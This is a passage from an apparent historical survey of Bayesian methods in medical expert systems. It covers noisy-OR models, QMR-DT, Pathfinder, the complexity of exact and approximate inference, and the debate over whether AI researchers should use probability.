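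The noisy-OR, which treats diseases as independent causes of a finding, keeps the competition between them without requiring a full table. If one disease causes a cough 80 per cent of the time and another does so 50 per cent of the time, both fail in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of patients who have the two diseases, so 90 per cent have the cough. In general, for diseases with strengths p1 to pk,

P(finding | these diseases) = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pk)

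Ten possible causes therefore take ten numbers instead of 1,024. Henrion and colleagues credit the formula to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950 and to Pearl in 1986.

Most programs add one more number, the leak, for the chance that the finding occurs without any of the listed diseases. The leak covers false-positive tests, trivial illnesses and diseases missing from the program. Without the leak, a single finding that the patient's disease doesn't cause would have a probability of zero under the correct diagnosis and would rule that diagnosis out.

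An invented example shows how the three methods differ. Diseases A and B are independent, and each has a prior of 0.1. Each disease causes each of its findings 80 per cent of the time, and every finding has a leak of 1 per cent. The patient has four findings. The table gives the probability of disease A, which is also the probability of disease B:

| | Naive Bayes | Multimembership | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|
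| Both diseases can cause all four findings | 50% | 99.9% | 55% |
| A can cause only two of them, and B only the other two | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the first case, one disease is enough to explain everything, so a second is unlikely, but the multimembership model gives both a probability near 100 per cent. In the second case, the patient almost certainly has both diseases, but naive Bayes cannot give both a high probability because its probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. Only the noisy-OR gives a sensible answer in both cases.

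The noisy-OR assumes that diseases cause a finding independently of one another. Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991), in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, give one example in which this is reasonable and one in which it is not. An infected pouch in the bowel wall and a cancer of the colon can both cause blood in the stool, but they damage the bowel in different ways, so their chances of causing bleeding are largely independent. Myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, and an overactive parathyroid gland both cause muscle weakness by raising the level of calcium in the blood. Because they share this mechanism, the formula may give the wrong probability for a patient with both. The noisy-OR also cannot represent a disease that prevents a symptom, since adding a disease never makes a finding less likely.

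### Rebuilding INTERNIST-1's knowledge base

Shwe, Middleton and their colleagues used the noisy-OR to turn INTERNIST-1's knowledge base into a Bayesian network, which they called QMR-DT (DT stands for "decision theoretic"). It had 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. The number of entries in the full joint distribution over that many yes-or-no variables would have 1,377 digits. The network needed a strength for each arrow, a leak for each finding and a prior for each disease, or about 45,000 numbers in all, apart from adjustments to the priors for age and sex.

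This is much smaller than even a complete naive Bayes table for the same diseases and findings, which would have more than two million cells. Fewer than one in fifty of the possible pairs of disease and finding had a link, so the network could rely on the leak for all the others. A naive Bayes program can use the same shortcut, but QMR-DT also allowed for several diseases at once. This added almost no numbers, although the critics had assumed it would multiply them enormously.

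Other large networks of the period had even fewer arrows for each variable. Shwe and colleagues mention MUNIN, a Danish program for nerve disorders, which had over 1,000 variables and about 2,500 arrows. Henrion and colleagues describe a program for faults in electrical generators with about 1,000 variables and 1,300 arrows, most of them noisy-ORs. Its builders, who had no experience with probability, began with rules and certainty factors. They ran into difficulties and found a network a much more natural way to record what the experts knew about causes. These counts partly reflect the builders' decisions about which weak connections to ignore, but they show that useful programs could manage with few connections.

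The numbers in QMR-DT came mostly from existing sources. Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's developers, gave a range of probabilities for each of the five frequency scores, and the group used the midpoints: 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985. Each of the 40,740 link strengths therefore had one of five values. The project could reuse more than 20 person-years of medical work without asking an expert to review the links again.

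The leaks were harder to estimate. One member of the group looked at 44 findings and estimated how often a significant disease was responsible for each. The estimates rose with the import score, from about 39 per cent for the least important findings to 92 per cent for the most important. The group then calculated each leak from these estimates and how often the listed diseases should produce the finding. If those diseases cause a finding in 2 per cent of patients and account for 65 per cent of its occurrences, the remaining 35 per cent amount to a leak of about 1.1 per cent. The import score explained only 41 per cent of the variation in the estimates.

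For the priors, the group used records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. Only about 60 per cent of the diseases closely matched a category in the records, and the group used judgement to adjust some of the others. Rare diseases caused a different problem. The records, rounded to thousands, attributed all 3,000 discharges for a hormonal disorder called primary aldosteronism to women. The program therefore gave men a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise, and missed the diagnosis in a male patient. The group corrected the figure by assuming that 1,000 men had had the disease.

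QMR-DT still made several assumptions that Shwe and colleagues knew were false. It treated diseases as independent of one another, although a narrowed aortic valve makes heart failure much more likely. It had no intermediate states like Charniak's and no degrees of severity. It also treated a history of smoking as an effect of heart attacks. The researchers planned to correct the most harmful assumptions, which can be done in a network without starting again.

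### How QMR-DT performed

Middleton, Shwe and colleagues, in the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, tested the network on 23 teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*. They compared it with QMR itself and with a naive Bayes program that used QMR-DT's probabilities. The table shows how many times each one ranked the correct disease near the top of its list:

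| Rank of correct disease | QMR | QMR-DT | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| In the top 5 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| In the top 10 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 | 23 |

QMR-DT's rankings did not differ significantly from either of the others. The network had therefore replaced the hand-made scores with probabilities without losing much accuracy, but it had not improved on them. With only 23 cases, the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

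It was also a poor test of the network's main advantage, because every patient had a single disease and so the assumption that limits naive Bayes was true. QMR was at a disadvantage too, because its designers meant physicians to use it interactively, and here it had only one attempt at each case.

Middleton and colleagues then changed parts of the model to see which numbers mattered. Giving every disease the same prior made little difference, reducing the number of correct first choices from 12 to 10. Giving every finding the same leak did more damage, reducing the number of correct diseases in the top 20 from 20 to 16. But that shared leak was 1 in 100,000, far below the typical value of about 2 in 10,000, so a higher value might have done less harm.

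Apart from a case in which it identified the general condition but not the specific disease, QMR-DT did worst on a patient with thyroid cancer, ranking the cancer 57th. In *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System*, an earlier report on the same cases, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues attributed this partly to a missing arrow between two findings. The patient had a high level of a thyroid hormone because she was taking oral contraceptives, but the network didn't connect the two, so it favoured thyroid inflammation, which would explain the hormone level. The missing arrow can't be the whole explanation, because the naive Bayes version also lacked it and ranked the cancer second.

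### The same numbers under three assumptions

Heckerman and Shwe ran the more demanding test, using 20 cases from clinicopathological conferences, where physicians discuss a difficult patient and then learn what the autopsy found. Eleven of the patients had more than one disorder, and one had five. Heckerman and Shwe analysed each case with naive Bayes, the multimembership model and the noisy-OR network. All three used probabilities derived from QMR-DT, so any difference in their results came from the independence assumptions.

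The noisy-OR network agreed best with the autopsies overall. As in the example with diseases A and B, the multimembership model's probabilities were too high and those of naive Bayes were too low. In a patient with four disorders, the noisy-OR gave five diseases a probability above 50 per cent. Of the 50 diseases that the noisy-OR ranked highest, the multimembership model put 43 above 50 per cent and naive Bayes put none. Heckerman and Shwe had expected errors of this kind but were surprised by how large they were.

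Naive Bayes was closer to the truth in some patients who had only one disorder, as one would expect. The noisy-OR also made serious mistakes, ranking the correct disease 74th, 116th and 212th in three of the patients with a single disorder. This may be partly due to the standard of comparison, since an autopsy can reveal a disease that nobody could have inferred from the earlier findings. QMR-DT's remaining assumptions and the rough numbers it inherited probably contributed too.

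The three models would have been hard to tell apart on patients with only one disease. Most of the abdominal-pain trials involved such patients, which helps explain why correcting naive Bayes had improved the results so little there. When patients can have several diseases, the choice of assumption matters a great deal, and the convenient assumptions work badly.

### Pathfinder

Pathfinder, the expert system for lymph-node diseases, had the opposite difficulties. Two diseases seldom occupy the same part of a lymph node, so its designers could safely assume one disease at a time. But the findings were plainly related. In some diseases, a tissue sample with abundant follicles (round clusters of immune cells) is much more likely to have damaged channels between them.

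Accurate diagnosis is important in this field but difficult. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 cases of lymphoma in which specialists had to change up to 65 per cent of general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases. Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases and over 100 features that a pathologist might observe.

When the project began in 1983, the team shared the usual expectation that naive Bayes would perform badly. They first tried logical rules, certainty factors and the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which assigns degrees of support to groups of hypotheses. Then they reinterpreted the program's numbers as probabilities and assumed that the findings were independent, though everyone involved knew this was false. According to Henrion and colleagues, the expert noticed the improvement immediately, without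 knowing which method was in use. A later comparison confirmed that the Bayesian version did significantly better than certainty factors and Dempster–Shafer theory, both of which other researchers had adopted to avoid the defects of ordinary probability.

A different experiment, by Ben Wise in 1986, suggests that such differences matter when the evidence is weak or conflicting. Wise compared six ways of handling uncertainty on small and medium-sized sets of rules. Most of them did well when the evidence was strong and consistent. When it was not, the schemes that departed from probability could do badly, sometimes no better than random guessing.

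David Heckerman and the project's expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, next set out to represent the relations among Pathfinder's findings. They tried to draw the whole network at once and failed. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes the method that worked. Nathwani considered two similar diseases at a time and drew a small network of the features that helped to tell them apart. Heckerman's method then combined these into one large network. They built the network for the entire field this way in about 40 hours.

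The network still required about 75,000 probabilities, which would have been a lot of work for one expert. Heckerman reduced the work by asking Nathwani to group the diseases in which a given feature was equally likely. Nathwani then had to give only one answer per group, which cut the number of judgements to 14,000. This is another kind of independence, since within a group the probability of the feature does not depend on the exact disease. Counting cases would not have been feasible, because some of the probabilities were around one in a million.

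The forty hours were only part of the work on the network. Nathwani spent four months building and evaluating the complete model, which also included judgements about how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be. To compare minor harms with fatal ones, the team asked Nathwani how much money it would be worth to avoid a small risk of death. The answer was $20 for each one-in-a-million chance. If Nathwani would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, that harm was equivalent to a five-in-a-million chance of dying. With a scale like this, one can ask how much a more accurate probability is worth to a patient.

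Heckerman used such a comparison to judge that the network was worth the extra effort over naive Bayes. The test was not fully independent, because Nathwani had supplied the knowledge and taken part in the evaluation. Still, it showed what the count of table entries could not, that an expert could describe the dependences in a field of this size within a few months and that patients stood to gain from the work.

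## How hard the calculation is

A network can keep its probabilities in small tables and still be slow to use. Suppose 40 yes-or-no variables form a chain, with an arrow from each one to the next. The tables hold only 79 numbers, but the textbook way to find the probability of one variable is to add up the joint distribution over every combination of values of the other 39, a sum of about 550 billion terms. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, treated this sum as a separate problem that would remain even if someone found a compact way to store the distribution.

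Pearl had already found a way to avoid this difficulty for tree-shaped networks, in which no variable has more than one parent. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), he presented the method as an answer to what he called the myth that a practical program must "distort, modify or ignore at least some principles of probability calculus".

### Passing messages along a chain

Take the earlier chain of arterial sclerosis, left heart syndrome and a lung symptom, with the same invented numbers: the syndrome occurs in 20 per cent of patients with the disease, and the symptom in 80 per cent of patients with the syndrome and 5 per cent of those without it. Suppose also that 10 per cent of patients have the disease, and that 2 per cent of those without it have the syndrome. If a patient has the symptom, the program passes three messages between neighbouring variables:

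- From the symptom up to the syndrome: the symptom has a probability of 0.8 with the syndrome and 0.05 without it.
- From the syndrome up to the disease: the symptom has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20 with the disease, and 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065 without it.
- From the disease down to the syndrome: leaving the symptom aside, the syndrome has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038.

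The program then multiplies the values each variable received from above by those it received from below. For the disease, the products are 0.1 × 0.20 and 0.9 × 0.065, which give a posterior of 25 per cent. For the syndrome, they are 0.038 × 0.8 and 0.962 × 0.05, which give 39 per cent. The program never lists the eight combinations of the three variables.

The program has to keep the evidence from above and from below separate. If it used the disease's new probability of 25 per cent to recalculate the probability of the syndrome, it would count the symptom twice, and the syndrome's probability would rise from 39 to 53 per cent without any new evidence. Further rounds would push it towards 80 per cent. To prevent this, Pearl's method removes the syndrome's contribution from the probability of the disease before passing the rest back down.

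For a variable with n values and m children, each update takes 2n² + mn + 2n multiplications, or 14 for a yes-or-no variable with one child. Updating each of the 40 variables in the chain twice takes about 1,100 multiplications. The time grows with the number of variables on a single processor, or with the length of the longest path in the network if each variable has its own processor.

A tree allows only one direct cause for each effect. *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (Kim and Pearl, 1983) extended the method to variables with several parents, provided that no two variables have more than one path between them. In its example, Holmes's burglar alarm, explaining away occurs because the message that the alarm passes to the burglary depends on the probability of an earthquake, but only after a neighbour has called.

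The extension requires more computation because each update has to consider every combination of the parents' values, unless a formula such as the noisy-OR provides a shortcut.

### Networks with loops

Message passing can give wrong answers when two variables have more than one path between them. Suppose a power cut has a probability of 0.1 and always stops both the fan and the pump of a machine, and neither ever stops for another reason. The machine overheats exactly when both stop, so the probability of overheating is 0.1. Message passing gives 0.01, because it multiplies the fan's 0.1 by the pump's 0.1 as if the two were unrelated.

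In the *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* (1988), one contributor suggested passing messages round long loops anyway, as an approximation, but noted the concern that the messages might never settle. In the power-cut example, the messages would settle immediately but give the wrong answer.

One exact remedy is to assume each value of a well-chosen variable in turn, then weight the answers by the probability of each value. The machine certainly overheats if there is a power cut and certainly does not if there is none, so weighting these answers by 0.1 and 0.9 gives the correct 0.1. In a larger network, the program has to fix enough variables to break every loop. These variables are called a loop cutset, and each additional yes-or-no variable in the set doubles the number of runs. Suermondt and Cooper (1990), in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks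 Using Loop Cutsets*, showed that finding the best cutset is itself NP-hard and offered a quick method for finding a small one.

Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's 1988 method groups variables into clusters. *Local computation in junction trees* (Lauritzen 2003) describes how the construction starts. The program links any two parents of the same variable and drops the directions of the arrows. It then adds links until every loop of four or more variables has a link across it. A group of variables that are all linked to one another becomes a cluster if no other variable is linked to all of them. The program then joins the clusters into a tree.

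For the slippery pavement in the previous section, this gives three clusters: season, rain and sprinkler; rain, sprinkler and wet pavement; and wet pavement and slipperiness. Each cluster has a table with an entry for every combination of its variables' values, so the tables have 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 entries. HUGIN, a program described in *Propagation in Bayesian networks*, does its calculations on these tables rather than on the original network. To pass a message from the first cluster to the second, the program sums over the seasons and sends the probabilities of the four combinations of rain and sprinkler, which preserves the relation between the two. In the power-cut example, the corresponding message would give a probability of 0.1 that the fan and pump both stop and zero that only one does.

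The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest cluster, because a cluster's table doubles with each yes-or-no variable added to it. A network's treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster in the best arrangement. A chain has a treewidth of 1, and the pavement network has a treewidth of 2. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, the tables have at most about two million entries in total. With a treewidth of 50, a single table has more than two million billion entries, even if the network has few other variables.

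Exact calculation can therefore be easy in a large network and impossible in a smaller one. Shwe and colleagues report that methods based on Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's could calculate exactly with MUNIN, the network for nerve disorders, despite its 1,000 or more variables. The same methods could not do so with QMR-DT, the network built from INTERNIST-1's knowledge base, because so many of its diseases share findings.

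### Why no known method is fast for every network

Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof showed that the difficulty went beyond these particular methods. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains the essential idea, which is that a network can encode a logical puzzle.

Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Ben and Cal. At least one of Ann and Ben must come, Ann will come only if Cal does, and Ben and Cal refuse to come together. In the corresponding network, each guest has a probability of one half of coming, independently of the others. Each condition has a variable that is true exactly when the condition holds, with arrows from the guests it mentions. A last variable is true when all the conditions hold. Two of the eight possible guest lists work (Ann with Cal, and Ben alone), so the last variable has a probability of 2/8 of being true.

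With 100 guests and several hundred conditions, the network still needs only small tables, because a chain of intermediate variables can check the conditions one by one. The last variable has a probability above zero only if some guest list meets every condition. A method that calculated quickly with every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Nobody knows a method that can do this when conditions can mention three guests each.

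Every probability in this network is 0, 1/2 or 1, so nobody has to count cases or consult an expert to find them. Cooper's result is therefore only about computing time.

It might seem that an approximate answer would be easier. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that this is also NP-hard if the program must guarantee its accuracy. Huggins sets out the two kinds of guarantee they considered. If the true probability is p and the permitted error is ε, the estimate must lie

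- between p − ε and p + ε (an absolute guarantee), or
- between p / (1 + ε) and p × (1 + ε) (a relative guarantee).

A relative guarantee would solve the guest puzzle immediately, because the estimate can be zero only if the true probability is zero. An absolute guarantee takes a few more steps. The host assumes that all the conditions hold and estimates the probability that Ann comes. If she is on every workable list, any estimate with an error below one half will be above one half, and if she is on none, it will be below. If she is on only some, either choice is safe. The host can follow the estimate, fix that choice, and repeat the process for the next guest. The finished list is easy to check. The result also applies to methods that use random numbers and are only very likely to be accurate, unless a widely held belief about such methods is false.

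In 1997 Dagum and Luby published a more encouraging result, a fast randomised method with a relative guarantee for networks without extreme probabilities. This requirement limits how much a variable's parents can change its probability. If a finding occurs in 90 per cent of people with a disease and 5 per cent of those without it, the disease raises the finding's probability by a factor of 18. In the guest network, a condition's probability can change from 0 to 1, so the factor has no limit. Huggins concludes that near-certainty makes the calculation hard more than uncertainty does.

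### Hardness and the earlier objection

Cooper's result, the strongest argument that exact calculation was intractable, first appeared as a Stanford technical report in May 1987. The critics of the 1970s, whose main complaint had been about data, could not have based their objection on it. By 1987 the general belief that probability was impractical was already weakening. Pearl's method for trees was five years old, and supporters of probability had been holding workshops for two years.

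Cooper showed that no single method is likely to be fast on every network, but a hospital only needs a method that is fast on the networks it uses. The cluster method is fast on any network with a small treewidth. This is consistent with Cooper's result because NP-hardness concerns the worst case.

The result also gave little reason to prefer logical rules to probability. The guest puzzle is a problem in ordinary logic, so a program that had to decide whether an arbitrary set of such rules was consistent would face the same difficulty without using probability. MYCIN avoided this difficulty by using simple combining formulas that did not guarantee a correct answer.

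### An exact method for QMR-DT

QMR-DT was a hard test because it allowed a patient to have any combination of its 534 diseases. Shwe and colleagues calculated that adding up all the combinations would take more than 10^144 years on a hypothetical computer over 30 times as fast as a Cray supercomputer of the time.

Heckerman's *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (1989) introduced a much better exact method called Quickscore. It relies on the noisy-OR, in which a finding is absent only if every disease fails to cause it. Because QMR-DT also treats diseases as independent, Quickscore can handle each disease separately.

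Suppose diseases A and B each have a prior of 0.1 and an 80 per cent chance of causing a finding, and nothing else can cause it. The probability that A doesn't cause the finding is 0.92, which is the probability that A is absent (0.9) plus the probability that A is present but fails to cause the finding (0.1 × 0.2). The same is true of B, so the probability that the finding is absent is 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.846. With 534 diseases, this takes a product of 534 factors instead of a sum over 2^534 combinations. Several absent findings are no harder, since each disease still contributes one factor.

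Findings that are present are more difficult. The probability that two findings are both present is

1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent)

If each disease has an 80 per cent chance of causing each finding, the probability that both findings are absent is (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2)² = 0.817. The formula then gives 1 − 0.846 − 0.846 + 0.817, which is 0.124 when calculated from unrounded values. Repeating the calculation with A's prior set to 1 gives 0.668, and Bayes' theorem gives A a posterior of 0.1 × 0.668 / 0.124 = 54 per cent.

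Three positive findings need eight terms, and each further one doubles the number. For n diseases, the time is proportional to

n × (number of negative findings) × 2^(number of positive findings)

Quickscore's running time therefore grows exponentially with the number of positive findings in the patient, but not with the number of diseases. On a Macintosh II, it typically handled nine positive findings in less than a minute. If nine findings take a minute, 20 would take about 34 hours, and 36 would take about 250 years. Quickscore needed 15 minutes or less for only a quarter of the 400 cases in a test library.

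Heckerman suggested that a doctor in a hurry could enter the most important findings first and use the intermediate results. But some of the improvements QMR-DT needed to make its medicine more realistic would have made the calculation harder. Quickscore's separate factors no longer give the right answer if some diseases cause others, or if findings remain related once the diseases are known.

### Sampling and bounds

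Shwe and colleagues estimated the posteriors by simulation, using a method called likelihood weighting. The program draws an imaginary patient, choosing at random which diseases the patient has, and weights that patient by how probable the real patient's findings would be given those diseases. After many draws, the estimated posterior of a disease is the share of the total weight that belongs to imaginary patients who have it.

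Drawing diseases according to their priors is wasteful, because the most common diseases in QMR-DT have a prior of only 2 per cent and the rarest 2 in 100,000. The program therefore used a rough calculation to pick out about 20 likely diseases, then drew those more often and corrected the weights to compensate. It ran 40,000 draws for each patient and adjusted its choices as it went. Separate runs gave similar results on test cases with 30 findings, and the results were close to Quickscore's on cases small enough to check.

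Similar agreement was harder to get on the difficult cases from clinicopathological conferences. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 1999) reports that the original sampling method did not work satisfactorily on these cases. Michael Shwe and Gregory Cooper tested an improved version in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network*, and it gave reasonably accurate results on two of them.

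Jaakkola and Jordan examined 48 of these cases, which had a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61. The largest cluster had a median of 151.5 variables, so its table would have had more than 10^45 entries. Breaking the loops would have required fixing a median of 106.5 variables, which would have taken about 10^32 runs. They estimated that even Quickscore would have taken an average of 50 years per case.

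They avoided most of the work by replacing the awkward formula for a positive finding with a simpler one that is never too low. Suppose that two diseases each have a 50 per cent chance of causing a finding, again with no leak. One such replacement starts at 0.25 and doubles for each disease present:

| Diseases present | True probability of the finding | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 |
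| One | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The replacement is exact for one disease and too high otherwise. It lets each disease contribute a separate factor, as with an absent finding, so the number of terms no longer doubles. An adjustable number controls where the replacement matches the true curve, and the program chooses it to make the total error small. This is a variational method, which replaces a hard sum with a search for the best values of adjustable numbers. Jaakkola and Jordan used it for most positive findings and kept the exact formula for the 8 to 16 where the replacement would have added the most error.

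Four of the 48 cases had 20 or fewer positive findings, so Quickscore could compute exact answers for them to compare with the variational method's. Quickscore took an average of 26.9 seconds, and the variational method took 0.11 seconds with eight findings treated exactly. A doctor would have had to read the first 23 diseases on the variational method's list to find all of the 20 most probable. If the program had ignored the findings it did not treat exactly, the doctor would have had to read more than 50.

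The other 44 cases had no exact answer, so Jaakkola and Jordan ran the sampler twice, for much longer each time, and kept the 24 cases in which both runs agreed with the limits that the variational method guaranteed. On these, a doctor would have had to read the first 30 diseases on the variational list, which took 0.29 seconds to compute, or the first 70 on the list from a sampler that ran for 8.83 seconds. This comparison is less convincing than the one against exact answers, because the variational method had helped to choose the cases and nobody knows how well either method did on those left out.

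The method's guarantees were also weaker than its rankings. Across all 48 cases, it placed narrow limits on the posteriors of about a third of the diseases, but the limits for nearly half were too wide to be informative. Jaakkola and Jordan attributed this partly to Quickscore, which they used for the exact part of the calculation. Quickscore subtracts large, nearly equal numbers to get a tiny result, and it began to lose accuracy at about 16 positive findings.

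They argued that the theorems should not discourage approximation. Engineers can seldom solve the equations for a solid or a fluid exactly, yet approximate methods work well on many of them. The analogy is fair for ranking diseases, but it is weaker for choosing a treatment if the error in the program's estimate is unknown.

### Counting solutions and building circuits

Some later methods for exact calculation, such as weighted model counting, reverse Cooper's argument by turning a network into a logical puzzle. Each solution has a weight, and the total weight of the solutions gives the probability. In the guest example, each of the eight lists has a weight of 1/8, so the two that work total 2/8. This helps because programs for solving logical puzzles are good at discarding impossible combinations in large groups, and can often reuse partial results.

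A related approach compiles the network into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. The expression (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), from the example with diseases A and B, is a very small circuit. Compiling may be slow, but each later calculation takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

*Exploiting Evidence in Probabilistic Inference* (2005) applied this approach to random networks with 600 diseases and 4,100 findings, slightly larger than QMR-DT. It first made the logic of each noisy-OR explicit by adding a separate variable for whether each disease caused each finding. A general compiler could then match or improve on Quickscore without a formula designed for one kind of network. The compiler also worked on other networks with noisy-ORs, including those whose diseases depend on one another, which Quickscore could not easily handle.

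These methods are still exponential in the worst case, since no one knows how to find a small circuit for some networks. Researchers working on probabilistic circuits often avoid the problem by learning a circuit directly from data and restricting its form so that certain calculations always take a single pass. The designer then knows in advance how long an answer will take, but the restrictions may prevent the circuit from representing some relations in the data.

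## Why AI researchers dropped probability and took it up again

AI researchers lost interest in Bayesian programs about fifteen years before Cooper proved that exact calculation is hard in general, and many were already returning to probability when his proof appeared. The proof therefore doesn't explain either change of opinion. Several participants wrote about their reasons, but nearly all of them had taken a side.

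### Four reasons for the first change

Henrion and colleagues give four reasons why enthusiasm for the early Bayesian programs faded. The programs had poor interfaces and did not fit the way doctors worked. Critics distrusted the assumptions of naive Bayes and felt that formal calculation did not match the informal way people reason. The arrival of if-then rules as an appealing alternative was "perhaps the decisive blow". Finally, many researchers who took up rules had little exposure to, or interest in, probability or decision theory.

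Henrion, Breese and Horvitz all advocated decision theory, and the last reason is convenient for them because it attributes their opponents' view to unfamiliarity. Evidence from people who favored other approaches supports some of the four reasons better than others.

Poor interfaces probably mattered least to researchers. Szolovits and Pauker, who had been on the other side of the argument, wrote in 1993 that use of medical AI programs of every kind was still "minuscule". Doctors had to type in each patient's details, often in a different format and vocabulary for each program. Rule-based programs had this problem too, so it may explain why doctors ignored the Bayesian programs, but not why researchers preferred rules.

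The second reason has more support. Szolovits and Pauker recall that in the mid-1970s researchers often regarded Bayesian probability as the norm but thought it impractical. Heckerman, an advocate of probability, agrees that most objectors had practical worries, which came from the naive Bayes programs they knew.

The dates also suggest that distrust of Bayes' theorem came before rule-based systems became attractive. Adams cites papers from 1971 to 1974 in which medical researchers had already replaced the theorem with discriminant analysis or nonprobabilistic methods. Shortliffe and Buchanan did not publish their account of MYCIN's certainty factors until 1975, so MYCIN is unlikely to have caused these researchers to switch.

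Rules help explain where AI researchers went next. Glenn Shafer's account is useful because he had developed a rival to Bayesian probability and was not defending MYCIN either. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (1985), he explains that researchers liked being able to add or remove one rule at a time, which seemed to resemble the flexible way people acquire and use knowledge. A Bayesian model requires a specific set of probabilities, so researchers cannot add or remove them as freely. Expert systems also had early successes. Szolovits and Pauker mention programs that matched human experts at symbolic mathematics and at working out chemical structures.

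The evidence that AI researchers dropped probability because they had little exposure to it is mixed. Szolovits and Pauker note that in 1975 geneticists published techniques equivalent to Pearl's, but that computer scientists generally did not hear of them until shortly before 1993. This suggests that the field had little contact with statistics. But the best-known critics understood probability well. Gorry had built a Bayesian program, and Shortliffe and Buchanan had tried Bayes' theorem first. Unfamiliarity may explain why so many others accepted the critics' conclusion without checking it.

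### Cheeseman's defence of probability

By 1985, anyone who wanted a program to handle uncertainty could choose among certainty factors, fuzzy logic, Dempster–Shafer theory and several other schemes. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* argued that all of them were unnecessary. He compared the situation to the late 1970s, when Patrick Hayes showed that many supposedly new languages for representing knowledge were ordinary logic in another notation.

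Cheeseman's first claim was that a probability is a degree of belief given particular evidence. No proposition therefore has a single true probability, and people with different evidence can reasonably disagree, though ideal reasoners with the same evidence should agree. Defining probability as a frequency works poorly for small samples. If a treatment has worked for the only patient who received it, its success rate is 100 per cent, but nobody should be certain that it will work for the next patient.

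The second claim was that Bayesian analysis does not need vast amounts of data. Records of patients with exactly the same combination of symptoms are scarce, but Cheeseman replied that every method faces this shortage. The available facts seldom determine the probability that one wants, so any reasoner has to add an assumption. He recommended maximum entropy, which means choosing the distribution that is spread as evenly as the known facts allow. The measure of evenness is

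entropy = −(the sum of p × log₂ p over all the possibilities)

Suppose that 60 per cent of patients with a disease have a fever and 50 per cent have a rash, and that the program has no other information. The share with both could be anything from 10 to 50 per cent:

| Both | Fever only | Rash only | Neither | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% | 1.36 |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 1.97 |
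| 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 1.36 |

Entropy is highest when 30 per cent have both findings, the figure that independence gives (0.6 × 0.5). Cheeseman therefore regarded conditional independence as the only consistent assumption for someone who knows nothing about how the findings interact. The assumption also provides a baseline, because if far more than 30 per cent of real patients have both findings, the program's author has discovered a relation and should add it to the model.

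Third, Cheeseman answered the complaint that a single number cannot show how little someone knows. The chance of throwing a six is one in six with a fair die, and also with a die that is loaded in some unknown way, but a few hundred throws should change one's opinion of the loaded die and not of the fair one. A probability distribution over the possible values of that chance can record this difference. The difference does not affect a bet on the next throw, but it matters to someone who can pay for trial throws first.

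Cheeseman's last and most general claim was that any scheme for measuring plausibility must follow the rules of probability if it meets certain conditions. Citing a proof by the physicist Richard Cox, he argued that this holds for a scheme that uses a single number, agrees with logic when things are certain, gives the same answer whatever the order of the calculation, treats equivalent problems alike, and meets a few similar conditions. A rival scheme that also uses a single number is therefore either equivalent to probability or violates one of the conditions.

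### Weak points in the argument

An even spread of probability depends on how one lists the possibilities. If an infection is either viral or bacterial, equal priors give a bacterial infection a probability of 50 per cent. If the list is instead viral, streptococcal and other bacterial, the figure rises to 67 per cent without any new evidence. Bhatnagar and Kanal (1986), in *Handling Uncertain Information*, report that Ben Wise and Max Henrion raised this objection to maximum entropy, and also objected that the result can depend on the order in which one applies the known facts.

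Cheeseman was aware of the difficulty and gave the example of a ship lost in the Atlantic. The ship cannot be equally likely to be in every square mile and equally likely to be at every latitude, because the ocean is wider at some latitudes than at others. He thought the physical facts of a real problem usually settle which description to use, and that in complex cases there is "no substitute for a careful analysis". However, the critics had doubted that anyone could do such an analysis for hundreds of diseases.

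Maximum entropy also gives little help to a doctor who knows that two findings go together but can't say how often. Independence is then the wrong assumption, but the method can't improve on it without more definite information. Cheeseman distrusted experts' numbers because an expert may later give a completely different estimate, and he preferred to build expert systems directly from data. This preference is hard to reconcile with his reply to the demand for data, since it requires the records that critics said were missing.

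He was also willing to treat a proposition as certain once its probability was close enough to 1, so that a program could use ordinary logic. Neufeld (1997), in *Directions in uncertainty reasoning*, describes a well-known problem with such thresholds, the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. A program that accepts anything above 99 per cent will conclude that each ticket loses, and so that no ticket wins, although one must.

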